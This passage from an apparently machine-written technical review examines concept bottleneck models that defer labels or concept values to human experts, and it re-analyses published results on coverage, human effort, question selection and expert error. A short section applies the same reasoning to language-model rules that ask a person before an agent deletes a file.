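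The full model's coverage also fits this account. It deferred 18.4% of the labels, close to the expected share of cats and deer, and the three runs agreed to within a tenth of a point. If cats and deer make up 18.4% of the test images, guessing between them would lower the concept-only version's accuracy by 9.2 points, to 90.8%. The simplest reading is that people described every image in full, the model looked up the class when the description matched only one, and people then labelled the cats and deer. On this reading, the model's own labels were all correct, but it did almost none of the visual recognition.

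The experiment's assumption that people never get a concept wrong is also hard to believe, since they sometimes mislabel images in CIFAR-10H. For eight of the classes, the 16 concept values are enough to identify the class, so someone who reports them all correctly should not then mislabel the image. The deferring black box could ask only for the fallible labels, while the bottleneck could also ask for the perfect concept values. Some, and perhaps all, of the bottleneck's 3.7-point lead at λ = 0 may come from that difference. At λ = 0.5, when asking for help was heavily penalized, the black box led by 4.9 points.

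### Counting all the questions

Task coverage can overstate a model's independence because it leaves out the answers people give about concepts. On the synthetic data at λ = 0.20, the model gave 94.7% of the labels itself, but people supplied 51.8% of the concept values. At λ = 0.25, the model deferred only about 1% of the labels, but people still supplied over a third of the concept values.

Concept coverage therefore needs to appear beside task coverage. It also needs the number of concepts, because a small percentage of a long list can be a lot of work. For the 112 concepts used with CUB, a concept coverage of 99% still means more than one question per photograph. With n concepts, the average number of human answers per case is

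(1 − task coverage) + n·(1 − concept coverage).

If people did supply everything in the CIFAR-10H experiment at λ = 0, they gave 16.2 answers per image, compared with the one answer needed to label the image directly.

This count changes the comparison with the black box on the synthetic data. Pugnana and colleagues report that the black box's task coverage was 6% at λ = 0.05 and 55% at λ = 0.15, against 30% and 83% for their model, with comparable accuracy. They take the higher coverage as a sign that their model does not rely too much on the expert. But at λ = 0.15 the black box deferred 0.45 answers per case, all of them labels, while their model deferred 0.17 labels per case and 64% of the concept values. Even with a single concept, that would be 0.81 answers per case, and each further concept adds 0.64. The bottleneck's label predictor probably deferred less often because people had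 already improved its inputs.

A plain count gives every question the same weight, although a concept is probably easier to provide than a final label. The second term should therefore be multiplied by r, the effort of providing a concept relative to that of providing a label. A researcher could estimate r by timing people on both tasks, but the preprint's human answers come from existing annotations and simulations.

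### Why equal λ is not equal effort

The same λ can lead to different numbers of deferrals in different systems. The black box can defer only once per case, while a bottleneck with ten concepts can defer up to eleven times. Comparing the two at λ = 0.10 gives each deferral the same penalty but doesn't control how many deferrals each system makes.

Even two versions of the same model can respond differently to the same λ. The table shows several results on the synthetic data with perfect experts. The last row uses the softmax loss, and the others use the asymmetric version.

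| What the model can defer | λ | Labels people give | Concept values people supply | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.05 | 69% | 0% | 98.2% |
| Labels only | 0.10 | 17% | 0% | 88.0% |
| Concepts only | 0.15 | 0% | 67% | 90.7% |
| Both | 0.15 | 17% | 64% | 95.0% |
| Both, softmax loss | 0.30 | 17% | 42% | 95.7% |

When people provide 17% of the labels under either loss, the softmax version matches the asymmetric version's accuracy but requires about a third fewer concept values from them. Comparing the two at λ = 0.15 would have hidden this, because the softmax version is then more accurate (98.0%) but defers twice as many labels. The softmax version also kept deferring when no question was useful enough to justify its penalty. Its λ is badly calibrated, so a user could not read the penalty for a question from it, but that need not matter to a clinic that tries several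 settings and picks one with a workload it can manage.

Matching task coverage isn't enough for a fair comparison of accuracy either. The label-only version at λ = 0.10 and the full model at λ = 0.15 both leave 17% of the labels to people. The full model is seven points more accurate because people also supply 64% of its concept values. Whether the added accuracy justifies the extra human work depends on r.

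If every question takes the same effort, as a shared λ implies, the full model compares poorly with the label-only version. The label-only version at λ = 0.05 needs 0.69 answers per case and reaches 98.2% accuracy, while the full model at λ = 0.15 needs at least 0.81 and reaches 95.0%. With ten concepts, the full model would need 6.6 answers per case, and a concept answer would have to take less than a twelfth of the effort of a label for the total effort to match. Its accuracy would still be three points lower. However, the full model computes 83% of the labels from concepts, whereas the label-only version leaves more than two thirds of the decisions to the expert.

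Even within a single model, λ does not reliably control the rate of deferral. At λ = 0.05, the full model's task coverage averaged 30% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. A hospital that trained the model once might have far more or far fewer cases to review than it planned.

A sound comparison would plot each system's accuracy against human effort, from no help to people answering everything, and repeat the plot for a few plausible values of r. A result at one setting could support either system, because their order can change as human effort changes. On CIFAR-10H, for example, the deferring bottleneck beats the black box when there is no penalty for asking questions and loses to it when the penalty is high.

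*DeCoDe* (Chengbo He and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept bottleneck system that leaves each decision to the model, a person, or both together. Its training loss balances accuracy against human effort. The paper reports that the system significantly outperforms the model alone, people alone and traditional deferral. A system that consults people more often should be more accurate if those people are good, so the comparison with traditional deferral supports the method only if both systems used about the same amount of human effort.

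### Two descriptions of the same result

When Pugnana and colleagues revised their abstract for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they replaced "at the cost of deferring more to humans" with "by deferring only when needed". The first wording presents extra human work as a drawback of achieving accuracy, while the second suggests that the model defers little more than it has to.

The preprint's numbers fit the first wording better, though the conference version may have revised them. With the asymmetric loss, people supplied more than 60% of the concept values in every setting of the full model that reached 95% accuracy on the synthetic data. They still supplied 42% with the softmax version in the table above. On CIFAR-10H, the gain in accuracy disappeared once the penalty for deferring became high.

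Some of the questions were also unnecessary for the final decision. When Pugnana and colleagues lowered λ from 0.15 to zero in the concept-only version, the share of concept values that people supplied rose from 67% to 100%. Concept accuracy rose from 99.1% to 100%, so the extra questions reduced the model's loss. Label accuracy rose from 90.7% to 90.9%, a difference of less than one of the 200 test cases.

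## Can asking about a few concepts replace handing over the whole case?

A model that decides separately whether to ask about each concept can waste questions on values that make no difference to the label. It could instead work out how certain the label is, answer if it is certain enough, and otherwise ask a person about the concepts most likely to settle the label. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) presents such a system for yes-or-no labels, called a conceptual safeguard, and uses "confirmation" to mean a person's answer about a concept.

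A safeguard is added to a concept bottleneck model after training. It abstains instead of learning to defer, so it needs no examples of an expert's answers. It assumes that people confirm concepts correctly.

### When the model abstains

The concept predictor gives a probability qₖ that each concept k is present. From these, the model computes the probability of a "yes" label. For a threshold τ between 0 and 0.5, it predicts "no" if this probability is below τ, predicts "yes" if it is above 1 − τ, and abstains in between. At τ = 0.10, it labels a lesion "melanoma" only if the probability of melanoma is above 90%.

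Because of independent training, the label predictor f has learned from definite concept values, but the concept predictor supplies only probabilities. Rounding each one to "present" or "absent" would hide how unsure the concept predictor was. Joren and colleagues instead run f on every possible combination c of concept values and average the results, weighting each combination by its probability:

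P(yes) = Σ_c f(c) · Πₖ qₖ^(cₖ) · (1 − qₖ)^(1 − cₖ).

Averaging f over every combination of the 17 yes-or-no concepts in the skin data takes 131,072 evaluations. With 112 bird concepts it would take about 5 × 10³³, so the average has to be estimated from a random sample of combinations.

If the model is calibrated, the safeguard guarantees that at least 1 − τ of the model's own labels are right. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability t of "yes", a share t really are "yes". Each label it assigns, whether "yes" or "no", then has at least a 1 − τ chance of being right, so the average cannot be lower.

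Calibrating the two predictors separately does not ensure this. The formula also assumes that the concepts capture everything in the image relevant to the label, and that they are independent of one another given the image. Suppose that, given an image, there is a 50% chance that a lesion has both an atypical network and a veil, and a 50% chance that it has neither. If f gives 0.90 when both are present and 0.10 otherwise, the probability of melanoma is 0.50. The formula treats all four combinations as equally likely and gives 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30.

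### Which concept to confirm

Take a model with only two concepts, an atypical network and a blue-whitish veil. Suppose f gives a 2% chance of melanoma with neither sign, 30% with only the network, 60% with only the veil, and 97% with both. For one lesion, the concept predictor puts the network at 0.90 and the veil at 0.60. Rounding would make both present and give a confident "melanoma". The weighted average is

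0.54 × 0.97 + 0.36 × 0.30 + 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.02 ≈ 0.67,

so at τ = 0.10 the model abstains.

To choose a question, Joren and colleagues compute a gain for each concept:

gain = q(1 − q)(f₁ − f₀)²,

where f₁ and f₀ are the label probabilities with the concept present and absent. This is the variance of the label probability after the person's answer. It is zero if the concept predictor is already certain, and also if the concept makes no difference to the label.

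| Concept | q | f₁ | f₀ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veil | 0.60 | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.105 |
| Atypical network | 0.90 | 0.702 | 0.368 | 0.010 |

The veil's gain is about ten times higher, so the dermatologist should look for a veil first. If there is one, the probability rises to 0.933 and the model answers "melanoma". If there is none, it drops to 0.272, and the next question is about the network. Without a network, the probability is 0.02 and the model answers "benign". With one, it is 0.30, no questions remain, and the dermatologist has to make the diagnosis. If the model's probabilities are right, the dermatologist answers an average of 1.4 questions per lesion, and the answers settle 64% of such lesions. The other 36% still need a full diagnosis.

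The deferring concept bottleneck model lacks the factor (f₁ − f₀)². But a high gain does not guarantee that an answer will settle the case. Suppose the label probability is 0.50. One question would move it to 0.20 or 0.80 with equal chance. Its gain is 0.09, but neither answer would end the abstention at τ = 0.10. Another question has a 10% chance of moving the probability to 0.95 and otherwise moves it to 0.45. Its gain is only 0.0225, although it is the only one of the two that can end the abstention by itself. The formula also misses concepts that matter only in combination. If the label depends on whether two concepts match, and each is equally likely to be present or absent, both have a gain of zero.

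### Results on birds and skin lesions

Joren and colleagues tested the safeguard on six tasks. Two use Derm7pt, a set of skin images with expert labels, one to detect melanoma and the other to detect skin cancer more broadly. Two use CUB, one to recognise warblers and the other flycatchers. The last two are synthetic tasks with three concepts, which are slightly noisy in one task and very noisy in the other. The table gives coverage at τ = 0.10. The last two columns include confirmations with a budget of 20%. The concepts to confirm are chosen at random for the plain bottleneck and by highest gain for the safeguard.

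| Task | Unrestricted network | Plain bottleneck | Safeguard | Plain bottleneck, random questions | Safeguard, chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Flycatcher | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 46.2% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| Synthetic, less noise | 32.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 33.9% | 44.7% |
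| Synthetic, more noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.2% |

The table uses a fixed threshold, so the accuracy for each figure is at least 90% only if the model is well calibrated. On melanoma, the model abstains on most lesions without confirmation but labels nearly three quarters of them with it. On warblers, the unrestricted network labels every photograph without help. For skin cancer, the chosen questions add only about two points.

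The flycatcher results at τ = 0.05 show the effect of each part of the method. Without confirmations, the plain bottleneck labelled 26.9% of photographs and the safeguard labelled none, so accounting for uncertain concepts made the model more cautious. Coverage rose only when people confirmed concepts. After random confirmations, the plain bottleneck labelled 46.2% and the safeguard 63.5%. After chosen confirmations, the safeguard labelled 84.6%.

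These percentages probably come from test sets of only 52 flycatcher images and 70 melanoma images, since the figures are all multiples of 1/52 and 1/70 respectively. The increase from 63.5% to 84.6% would then be a difference of 11 photographs. It is also hard to tell how much work a given budget requires, because Joren and colleagues describe the budget as controlling how many examples people confirm, and each bird photograph has 112 concepts to ask about.

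More questions did not always help, either. At τ = 0.05, the safeguard labelled every flycatcher photograph with a 10% budget but only 84.6% with a 20% budget. One possible reason is that the method chooses all its questions before anyone answers. This lets a clinic give a dermatologist one list for a whole batch of lesions, but the list cannot change after the answers come in. In the two-concept example, a dermatologist asked both questions might report a veil but no atypical network. The first answer would raise the probability to 0.933, and the second would lower it to 0.60, so the model would abstain again.

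In the synthetic tasks, no choice of questions can remove all the uncertainty, because the labels are random even when all three concepts are known. The probability of "yes" is the logistic function of c₁ + 2c₂ + 3c₃ − 2. Only two of the eight combinations of concept values give a probability above 0.95, and none gives one below 0.05. At τ = 0.05, a calibrated model must therefore abstain on the other six, whatever people confirm.

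Asking people to confirm concepts may still save expert time. Joren and colleagues point out that a non-expert may be able to confirm that a bird has a red wing, while naming the species could take an expert. Their experiments do not measure this difference.

### Counting the work on Sudoku boards

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that makes human work easy to count. The task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks, and a concept holds if its row, column or block contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A board is valid exactly when all 27 hold, so the concepts are complete by construction.

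The researchers generated 1,000 boards, half of them valid, with printed and handwritten digits. They used 600 for training, 200 for setting the threshold and 200 for testing, and drew each board at 50 or 10 pixels per cell. They set τ so that the model's own labels should be 99% accurate. When the model defers a board, a person checks one concept at a time, and the model recomputes the label probability after each answer. The checks stop once the probability leaves the uncertain range.

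They measure the benefit as

WorkSaved = coverage − average share of concepts verified.

A model that labels 84% of boards after people check an average of 2% of the concepts saves 82% of the work. The results below are for the plain concept bottleneck model.

| Concepts checked per deferred board | Deferred boards settled, 50 px | Coverage, 50 px | WorkSaved, 50 px | Deferred boards settled, 10 px | Coverage, 10 px | WorkSaved, 10 px |
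|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.8% | 79.8% | | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Up to 1 | 19% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 15% | 64.7% | 63.2% |
| Up to 3 | 35% | 84.0% | 81.9% | 29% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| Up to 27 | 61% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 72% | 88.5% | 66.6% |

Three answers out of a possible 27 therefore settle about a third of the deferred boards. At 50 pixels, the shares of deferred boards settled look too high given the coverage figures, because the model deferred 20% of boards and one question adds only two points of coverage. The shares are probably averages over the ten training runs, with each run weighted equally regardless of how many boards it deferred.

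The best number of questions depends on image quality. WorkSaved peaked with three questions per deferred board at 50 pixels and with eight at 10 pixels. Compared with asking no questions, choosing the number using the validation boards improved WorkSaved by 3.1 points at 50 pixels and 11.9 at 10 pixels.

At 10 pixels the model has more to gain because small errors add up over 27 concepts. Concept accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from about 25% to 59%. (If errors were independent, 97.5% accuracy would put a mistake on half the boards. The actual share is lower because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once.)

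The accuracy target also matters. When Skirzyński and colleagues required only 90% accuracy, the plain bottleneck labelled 99.4% of boards at 50 pixels without any questions, so only 0.6% were left to ask about.

However, WorkSaved understates the benefit of full checking. If a board stays deferred after all 27 checks, the metric counts the checks as work and also gives no credit for the board, as if someone had to start again. But a person who has checked every rule already knows whether the board is valid. Removing this double count would raise the figures for full checking to as much as 86% at 50 pixels and 78% at 10 pixels, compared with about 84% and 70% for three questions, so full checking would no longer appear worse. The double count would be appropriate for melanoma, where a doctor can know all the signs and still be unsure of the diagnosis.

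### Why boards stay deferred when every concept is known

After every concept was set to its true value, the plain bottleneck still deferred 42% of the boards it had deferred at 50 pixels. Wrong or missing concepts cannot explain this, so the fault lies in the label predictor, which had to learn the validity rule from 600 boards.

That label predictor is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of concept values into a probability. Each broken rule lowers the predicted probability that the board is valid only somewhat, although in Sudoku a single broken rule makes a board invalid. Every invalid board in the benchmark breaks at least two rules. The plain bottleneck gave boards with two broken rules an average probability of 0.89 of being valid, compared with 0.77 for three broken rules and 0.54 for four. Each additional broken rule lowers the log-odds by about one. If that continued,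 a board would need six or seven broken rules before its probability of being valid fell to about 0.1.

Since the rule is known, a developer could write it into the model. Skirzyński and colleagues did this in a separate test with mislabelled training boards. With 30% of the labels flipped, the written rule lost no accuracy, a learned label predictor lost about five points, and an unrestricted network lost about twenty.

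With a written rule, one confirmed violation would show that a board is invalid, and 27 answers would be enough to classify any board. Valid boards could still require many questions. If the model assigned each of the 27 rules an independent 99% probability of being satisfied, the board would have only a 76% chance of being valid. A person would have to confirm 26 of the rules to raise that to 99%.

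### Comparing architectures

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested concept embedding models, probabilistic concept bottleneck models and energy-based concept bottleneck models. The probabilistic models represent each concept as a distribution, and the energy-based models learn concepts and labels jointly. The table gives results at 50 pixels with a 99% accuracy target.

| Model | WorkSaved, no questions | WorkSaved, up to 3 | WorkSaved, up to 27 | Deferred boards left when all concepts are known |
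|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 42% |
| Concept embedding model | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 12% |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 38% |
| Unrestricted network | 2.6% | | | |

Only the concept embedding model saved significantly more work when people could check everything. It was better at recognising invalid boards, giving those with four broken rules an average 0.14 probability of being valid. It lost this advantage when people could check only 10 pixels, and 31% of its deferred boards stayed deferred, about the same as for the plain bottleneck. The ranking is uncertain because most of the standard errors in the last WorkSaved column are around 10 points or more. In some runs, no threshold reached the target on the validation boards, and the researchers counted coverage as zero.

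The unrestricted network's poor result is weak evidence about black boxes in general. The concept models learned from 27 extra labels per board, and their network combined the digits of each row, column and block before predicting anything. The unrestricted network had to learn those groups from 600 examples. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that dividing the task into concepts and a rule explains the difference, but their comparison does not separate the effect of that division from the effect of the built-in grouping.

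### When correct answers do not help

The same paper includes a second benchmark, in which models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. With the right seven concepts, the plain bottleneck's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 91.8% when at most one concept was corrected per robot. Correcting all of them gave 92.0%, so asking about one well-chosen concept provided almost all the benefit. An unrestricted network reached 88%.

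The researchers then replaced the concept "pointy feet" with six concepts, one for each foot shape in the training pictures. Forty percent of the test robots had other foot shapes. These were plainly visible, but no concept described them, so all six concepts were false for those robots. Even with every concept corrected, the bottleneck classified only 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Overall, it remained about two percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted network.

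Asking about a useful concept also doesn't help if the label predictor ignores that concept. The concept predictor could not tell whether a robot had knees, so Skirzyński and colleagues tried a model that ignored knees. It was more accurate before any corrections, but correcting every concept added only one or two points, compared with about eight for the original model. In the gain formula, ignoring a concept makes f₁ equal to f₀, so the model would never request that concept's value.

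Correct answers can lower accuracy if the label predictor relies on leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on 25 bird species by correcting every concept in two bottleneck models. Accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% in the model trained on human concept labels, but fell from 84.8% to 44.5% in the one trained on labels from an image–text model. This comparison comes from a single run, but the robot experiments showed the same pattern. Accuracy in those experiments also fell by a similar amount when the researchers only rounded the model's own concept predictions, which removed the leaked information without changing any answer. Conceptual safeguards avoid this problem by requiring independent training.

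### Other ways to choose the questions

Koh and colleagues asked about concepts in the same order for every image. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) introduced a policy that chooses the next concept based on the image and the answers so far. It scores each concept by adding the concept's uncertainty to its influence on the current label and subtracting the cost of asking, with weights tuned on validation data. They report accuracy gains of 5–10% over competitive baselines with five questions, on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays. In CUB, the bird dataset, the 112 concept values belong to 28 attributes such as wing colour, so if each question covers a whole attribute, five answers set about 20 values.

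Adding the terms lets an uncertain concept score highly even if it has no influence on the label, whereas multiplying them, as in the gain formula, gives such a concept a score of zero. As printed, the influence term averages the label probability over the possible answers and then measures how far this average is from the current probability. For the veil, the average is 0.6 × 0.933 + 0.4 × 0.272 = 0.67, which is the probability the model started with, so the veil's influence would be zero. The term works only because their label predictor takes concept probabilities directly as inputs, so the average can differ from the current probability.

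For the Sudoku boards, Skirzyński and colleagues adapted the gain formula to q(1 − q)|f₁ − f₀|, divided by the cost of the question. Before that division, the formula gives half the average amount by which an answer changes the label probability. Compared with the squared version, it gives more weight to uncertain concepts with a moderate effect. Suppose one concept has q = 0.5 and |f₁ − f₀| = 0.2, while another has q = 0.9 and |f₁ − f₀| = 0.5. The squared formula ranks the second concept higher (0.0225 against 0.01), while the absolute one ranks the first higher (0.05 against 0.045).

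*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* goes back to one order for all images. It ranks concepts by how much they reveal about the label and how little they overlap with those already chosen. It then trains separate label predictors for the first 8, 16, 32 and more concepts. On CUB, correcting the first 16 concepts gave 88.7% accuracy, and correcting the first 32 gave 98.5%. With the same corrections, the label predictor for all 112 concepts gave 83.0% and 91.9%, because it had not learned from a mixture of corrected and predicted values. A fixed list is easy to turn into a form, but people have to answer the same questions about every bird, however easy it is to identify.

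The paper's claim that the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts is weaker than it looks. The proof assumes that the chance of needing another level of concepts shrinks fast enough to offset the level's larger size. If each level doubles the list, the chance must halve each time. The fit on CUB gives a factor of 0.96 per step. If a step is a level, the paper's theorem implies that the number of questions grows almost in proportion to the number of concepts. If a step is a single concept, the average is about 27 questions. The analysis also assumes that questioning stops as soon as the predicted label is correct, which a person without the true label could not know.

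The paper also reports nearly perfect accuracy after three corrections on CelebA, a set of face photographs. The task is to predict whether annotators marked a face as attractive, and the published ranking of concepts puts "Attractive" first. If the experiment used that ranking, the first correction supplied the label the model was meant to predict.

| Method | Order of questions | When questions stop |
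|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues | Chosen per case, updated after each answer | The budget runs out |
| Joren and colleagues | Chosen per case, before anyone answers | The budget runs out |
| Skirzyński and colleagues | Chosen per case, updated after each answer | The label is certain enough, or the budget runs out |
| *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* | The same for every case | The chosen number of concepts is reached |

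### Language models that answer fixed questions

Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some language-model systems have the same structure. In what they call a typed decision model, a developer writes a list of questions with fixed options, which serve as the concepts, and the language model returns a probability for each option. A rule then serves as the label predictor, turning the answers into an action, such as allowing or blocking a software agent's next step.

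The gain formula applies here unchanged. Suppose an agent may delete a file only if a backup exists and the user asked for the deletion. The language model gives a probability of 0.99 that the backup exists and 0.60 that the user asked. If the two conditions are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.59. The gain from asking about the user's request is about 0.235, compared with 0.004 for the backup, so the system should ask a person about the request. A "yes" would raise the probability that both conditions hold to 0.99, and a "no" would rule out the deletion.

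Because the developer writes the rule, such a system avoids the problem of the Sudoku label predictor, and the full set of answers always determines what the rule prescribes. Its accuracy guarantee would still require calibrated probabilities from the language model. The rule could also omit something that matters, such as whether another program is using the file, and a person who answers only the listed questions could not mention it.

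## What happens when the people deferred to make mistakes?

Most results so far assume that people answer correctly. Real experts make mistakes, and they can be less accurate on the cases a model defers than they are on average. Suppose a dermatologist diagnoses 90% of lesions correctly, and a model defers the lesions it is least sure about. Many of these will be pale, blurred or unusual, which makes them hard for the dermatologist too.

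| | Lesions | Model correct | Dermatologist correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the model | 800 | 760 (95%) | 760 (95%) |
| Deferred | 200 | 150 (75%) | 140 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 910 (91%) | 900 (90%) |

A clinic that applied the 90% average to the deferred lesions would expect 760 + 180 = 940 correct diagnoses. It would actually get 760 + 140 = 900, ten fewer than if the model had diagnosed every lesion.

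The ideal rule avoids this error because it uses a, the expert's chance of being right on the particular case. With a = 0.70 and p = 0.75, the model should predict even when deferral carries no penalty. But it can only learn that a is low for such lesions if the training data include enough of the dermatologist's answers on them.

### Simulated experts on synthetic data

Pugnana and colleagues repeated their synthetic experiment with experts who are right 80% or 60% of the time. These simulated experts err at random, so a is the same for every case. The experiment therefore tests the effect of weaker experts, but not of experts who struggle with the same cases as the model. The table gives system accuracy at λ = 0.10. Without deferral, the model is right on about 83% of cases.

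| Concept expert | Label expert | Concept coverage | Defers both | Defers labels only | Defers concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 24% | 98.0% | 88.0% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 89.4% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| 100% | 80% | 24% | 88.5% | 82.5% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 82.0% | 82.5% | 83.4% |

With less accurate concept experts, the full model loses most of its lead over the version that defers only labels. It also defers on concepts far less often, as it should under the ideal rule. For a yes-or-no concept, deferral stops being worthwhile once λ reaches a − 0.5, where a is the expert's accuracy. This threshold is 0.50 for a perfect expert, 0.30 for an 80% accurate expert and 0.10 for a 60% accurate expert. In all three cases, concept deferral reached zero at exactly the threshold, so the model had learned how accurate its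 experts were.

When the model did defer, the answers were of little use. At λ = 0, experts who were right 80% of the time supplied 58% of the concept values in the concept-only version. Concept accuracy rose from roughly 84% without help to 88%, but label accuracy was 82.1%, no better than without deferral. Perfect answers had raised concept accuracy by about 16 points and label accuracy by about eight. At the same ratio, the 80% experts should have added about two points to label accuracy, but that is only four of the 200 test cases, so chance could easily hide the gain.

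When both experts were right 80% of the time, deferral brought almost nothing. Even at λ = 0, the full model reached only 84.4%.

Training with fallible experts may also make the model itself less accurate. With perfect concept experts and label experts who were 80% accurate, the full model at λ = 0.15 deferred no labels and reached 86.4% accuracy, while the concept-only version reached 90.7% with about the same help on concepts. A plausible cause is the expert-error term in the loss, which can blur the classifier. At λ = 0, where that term disappears, the full model was slightly more accurate than the concept-only version.

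### Uncertain annotators on CUB

The original annotators of the bird photographs in CUB recorded how certain they were by marking their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Pugnana and colleagues turned these marks into random concept answers, using a method from *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023). They assumed that the person who names the species is always right.

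At λ = 0.05 and below, the model deferred nearly every label, so system accuracy was close to 100%. Task coverage was 74.6% at λ = 0.10 and 88.9% at λ = 0.50. Concept accuracy levelled off near 94.9%, and the full model was no more accurate than the version that could defer only labels. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring concepts has no advantage when people may get them wrong.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because concept predictors for CUB are usually right about 95% of the time without help, so even careful annotators could add little. The perfect label expert also gives the right label for any deferred case whose concepts were wrong, which hides part of the damage from concept errors.

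The annotators' "mistakes" were also probably not all mistakes. CUB sets concept values per species, so a wrong guess about the breast of a bird photographed from behind counts as an error, even though nobody could have seen the breast in the photo. The two assumptions are hard to reconcile if the same person answers questions about both concepts and species, because a birdwatcher who always recognises the species could look up its usual wing colour.

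### How people express doubt about concepts

Collins and colleagues measured early on how uncertain people are about concepts. They first showed that marks such as "probably" are hard to use because a researcher has to decide what probability the word stands for, and different choices sometimes changed the corrected model's accuracy dramatically. Nor is it clear from the mark which alternatives the annotator is considering. An annotator may be sure that a bill is not rounded but unsure whether it is "dagger-shaped" or "pointed". Spreading the doubt over every possible shape made the corrections much less useful.

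Collins and colleagues asked 89 people online to each describe two birds by all 28 attributes in CUB. For each attribute, people selected the plausible values and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. This gave 4,984 answers. For about half of the photographs, the researchers chose birds that concept models had misclassified, so the set is closer than a random sample to what a deferring model would pass on.

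Most people's probabilities matched the recorded concept values fairly well, though partly because they correctly gave zero probability to rare values such as purple. A few people were very poorly calibrated. On average, people gave unlikely values too little probability and likely values too much, often rounding to 0 or 100%.

When Collins and colleagues entered these answers into trained concept embedding models, some answers corrected a wrong classification and others made a right one wrong. This happened even when they chose the questions with a near-ideal policy for finding the most helpful concept. Training the models on uncertain concept labels reduced the damage but did not remove it, and in their simulations too much uncertainty in training also did harm. The participants never saw a model's predictions, so the study measures the quality of their answers, not how people and models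 work together.

The damage from a wrong answer also depends on how much the model relies on its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared models that let different amounts of information bypass the concepts. Those that relied more on their concepts gained more from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones. This reliance makes a bottleneck's explanation faithful, but it also makes an expert's mistakes more harmful.

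### When people correct a working model

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues, including Pugnana, tested 705 people on two tasks. One group decided whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and the other told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, two of which the model labelled incorrectly. The model used six concepts. For the birds, the researchers chose photographs in which all six were visible and checked the concept labels by hand, which avoids the problem with CUB's species-level values.

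| What participants saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The label and concepts, which they could change | 83% | 83% |
| The model alone | 80% | 80% |

People did better when they saw the concepts than when they worked alone, but being able to change the concepts added almost nothing on average. About 35% of the people who could change a concept never did. Those who did were 86% accurate on the sparrows, significantly better than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the label. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have been more motivated, although leaving out participants who never changed a concept made no difference on the emails.

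The participants also changed concepts that were right. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones on the emails, and 33% and 5% on the sparrows. If a model got 90 of 100 email concepts right, people changing values at these rates would correct about two of the ten errors and introduce about eight new ones. Their changes would improve concept accuracy only if more than 29% of the email values, or 13% of the sparrow values, were wrong at the start. Some of these changes were probably experiments to see how the label would respond, so the rates probably overstate people's real errors. Still, a model that defers mainly on values it is likely to have wrong gives people fewer chances to change right ones.

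The participants in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) included 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a model that was right on seven of them. Seven of the 12 changed concepts, making 93 changes between them. The researchers classed 48 of these as attempts to correct an error and the other 45 as adjustments, which include exploring the model's behaviour. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's label.

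The same paper reports a study of 104 lay people who played blackjack with a model's advice. Of the 52 who could change concepts, 23 did. Across the two studies, the concept models brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. The dermatology study is too small to rule out a useful effect, and it had no group working without the model.

In both papers, people made every final decision and chose which concepts to change. Neither paper tested a model that decides when to ask a person, so they show how people behave with a concept bottleneck but not whether learned deferral would make better use of people's input.

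### What simulated experts leave out

A simulated expert answers without looking at the model's output, but real people may follow it. When the model mislabelled an email, 55% of the people who saw its label classified the email correctly, compared with 68% of those who also saw the concepts. For the sparrows that the model misclassified, the published averages imply that people were right about 69% of the time when working alone and about 55% of the time when they saw the model's label, though this difference was not statistically significant. A model that learns from people working alone may therefore overestimate how accurate people are when they can see its suggestions.

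One remedy is to ask for the person's answer before showing the model's. This works well for a deferred concept, because the person needs only the image. For a deferred diagnosis, it also withholds the other concept values, which may be useful. The alternative is to collect the training answers with the same display that people will use later, so that those answers reflect its influence.

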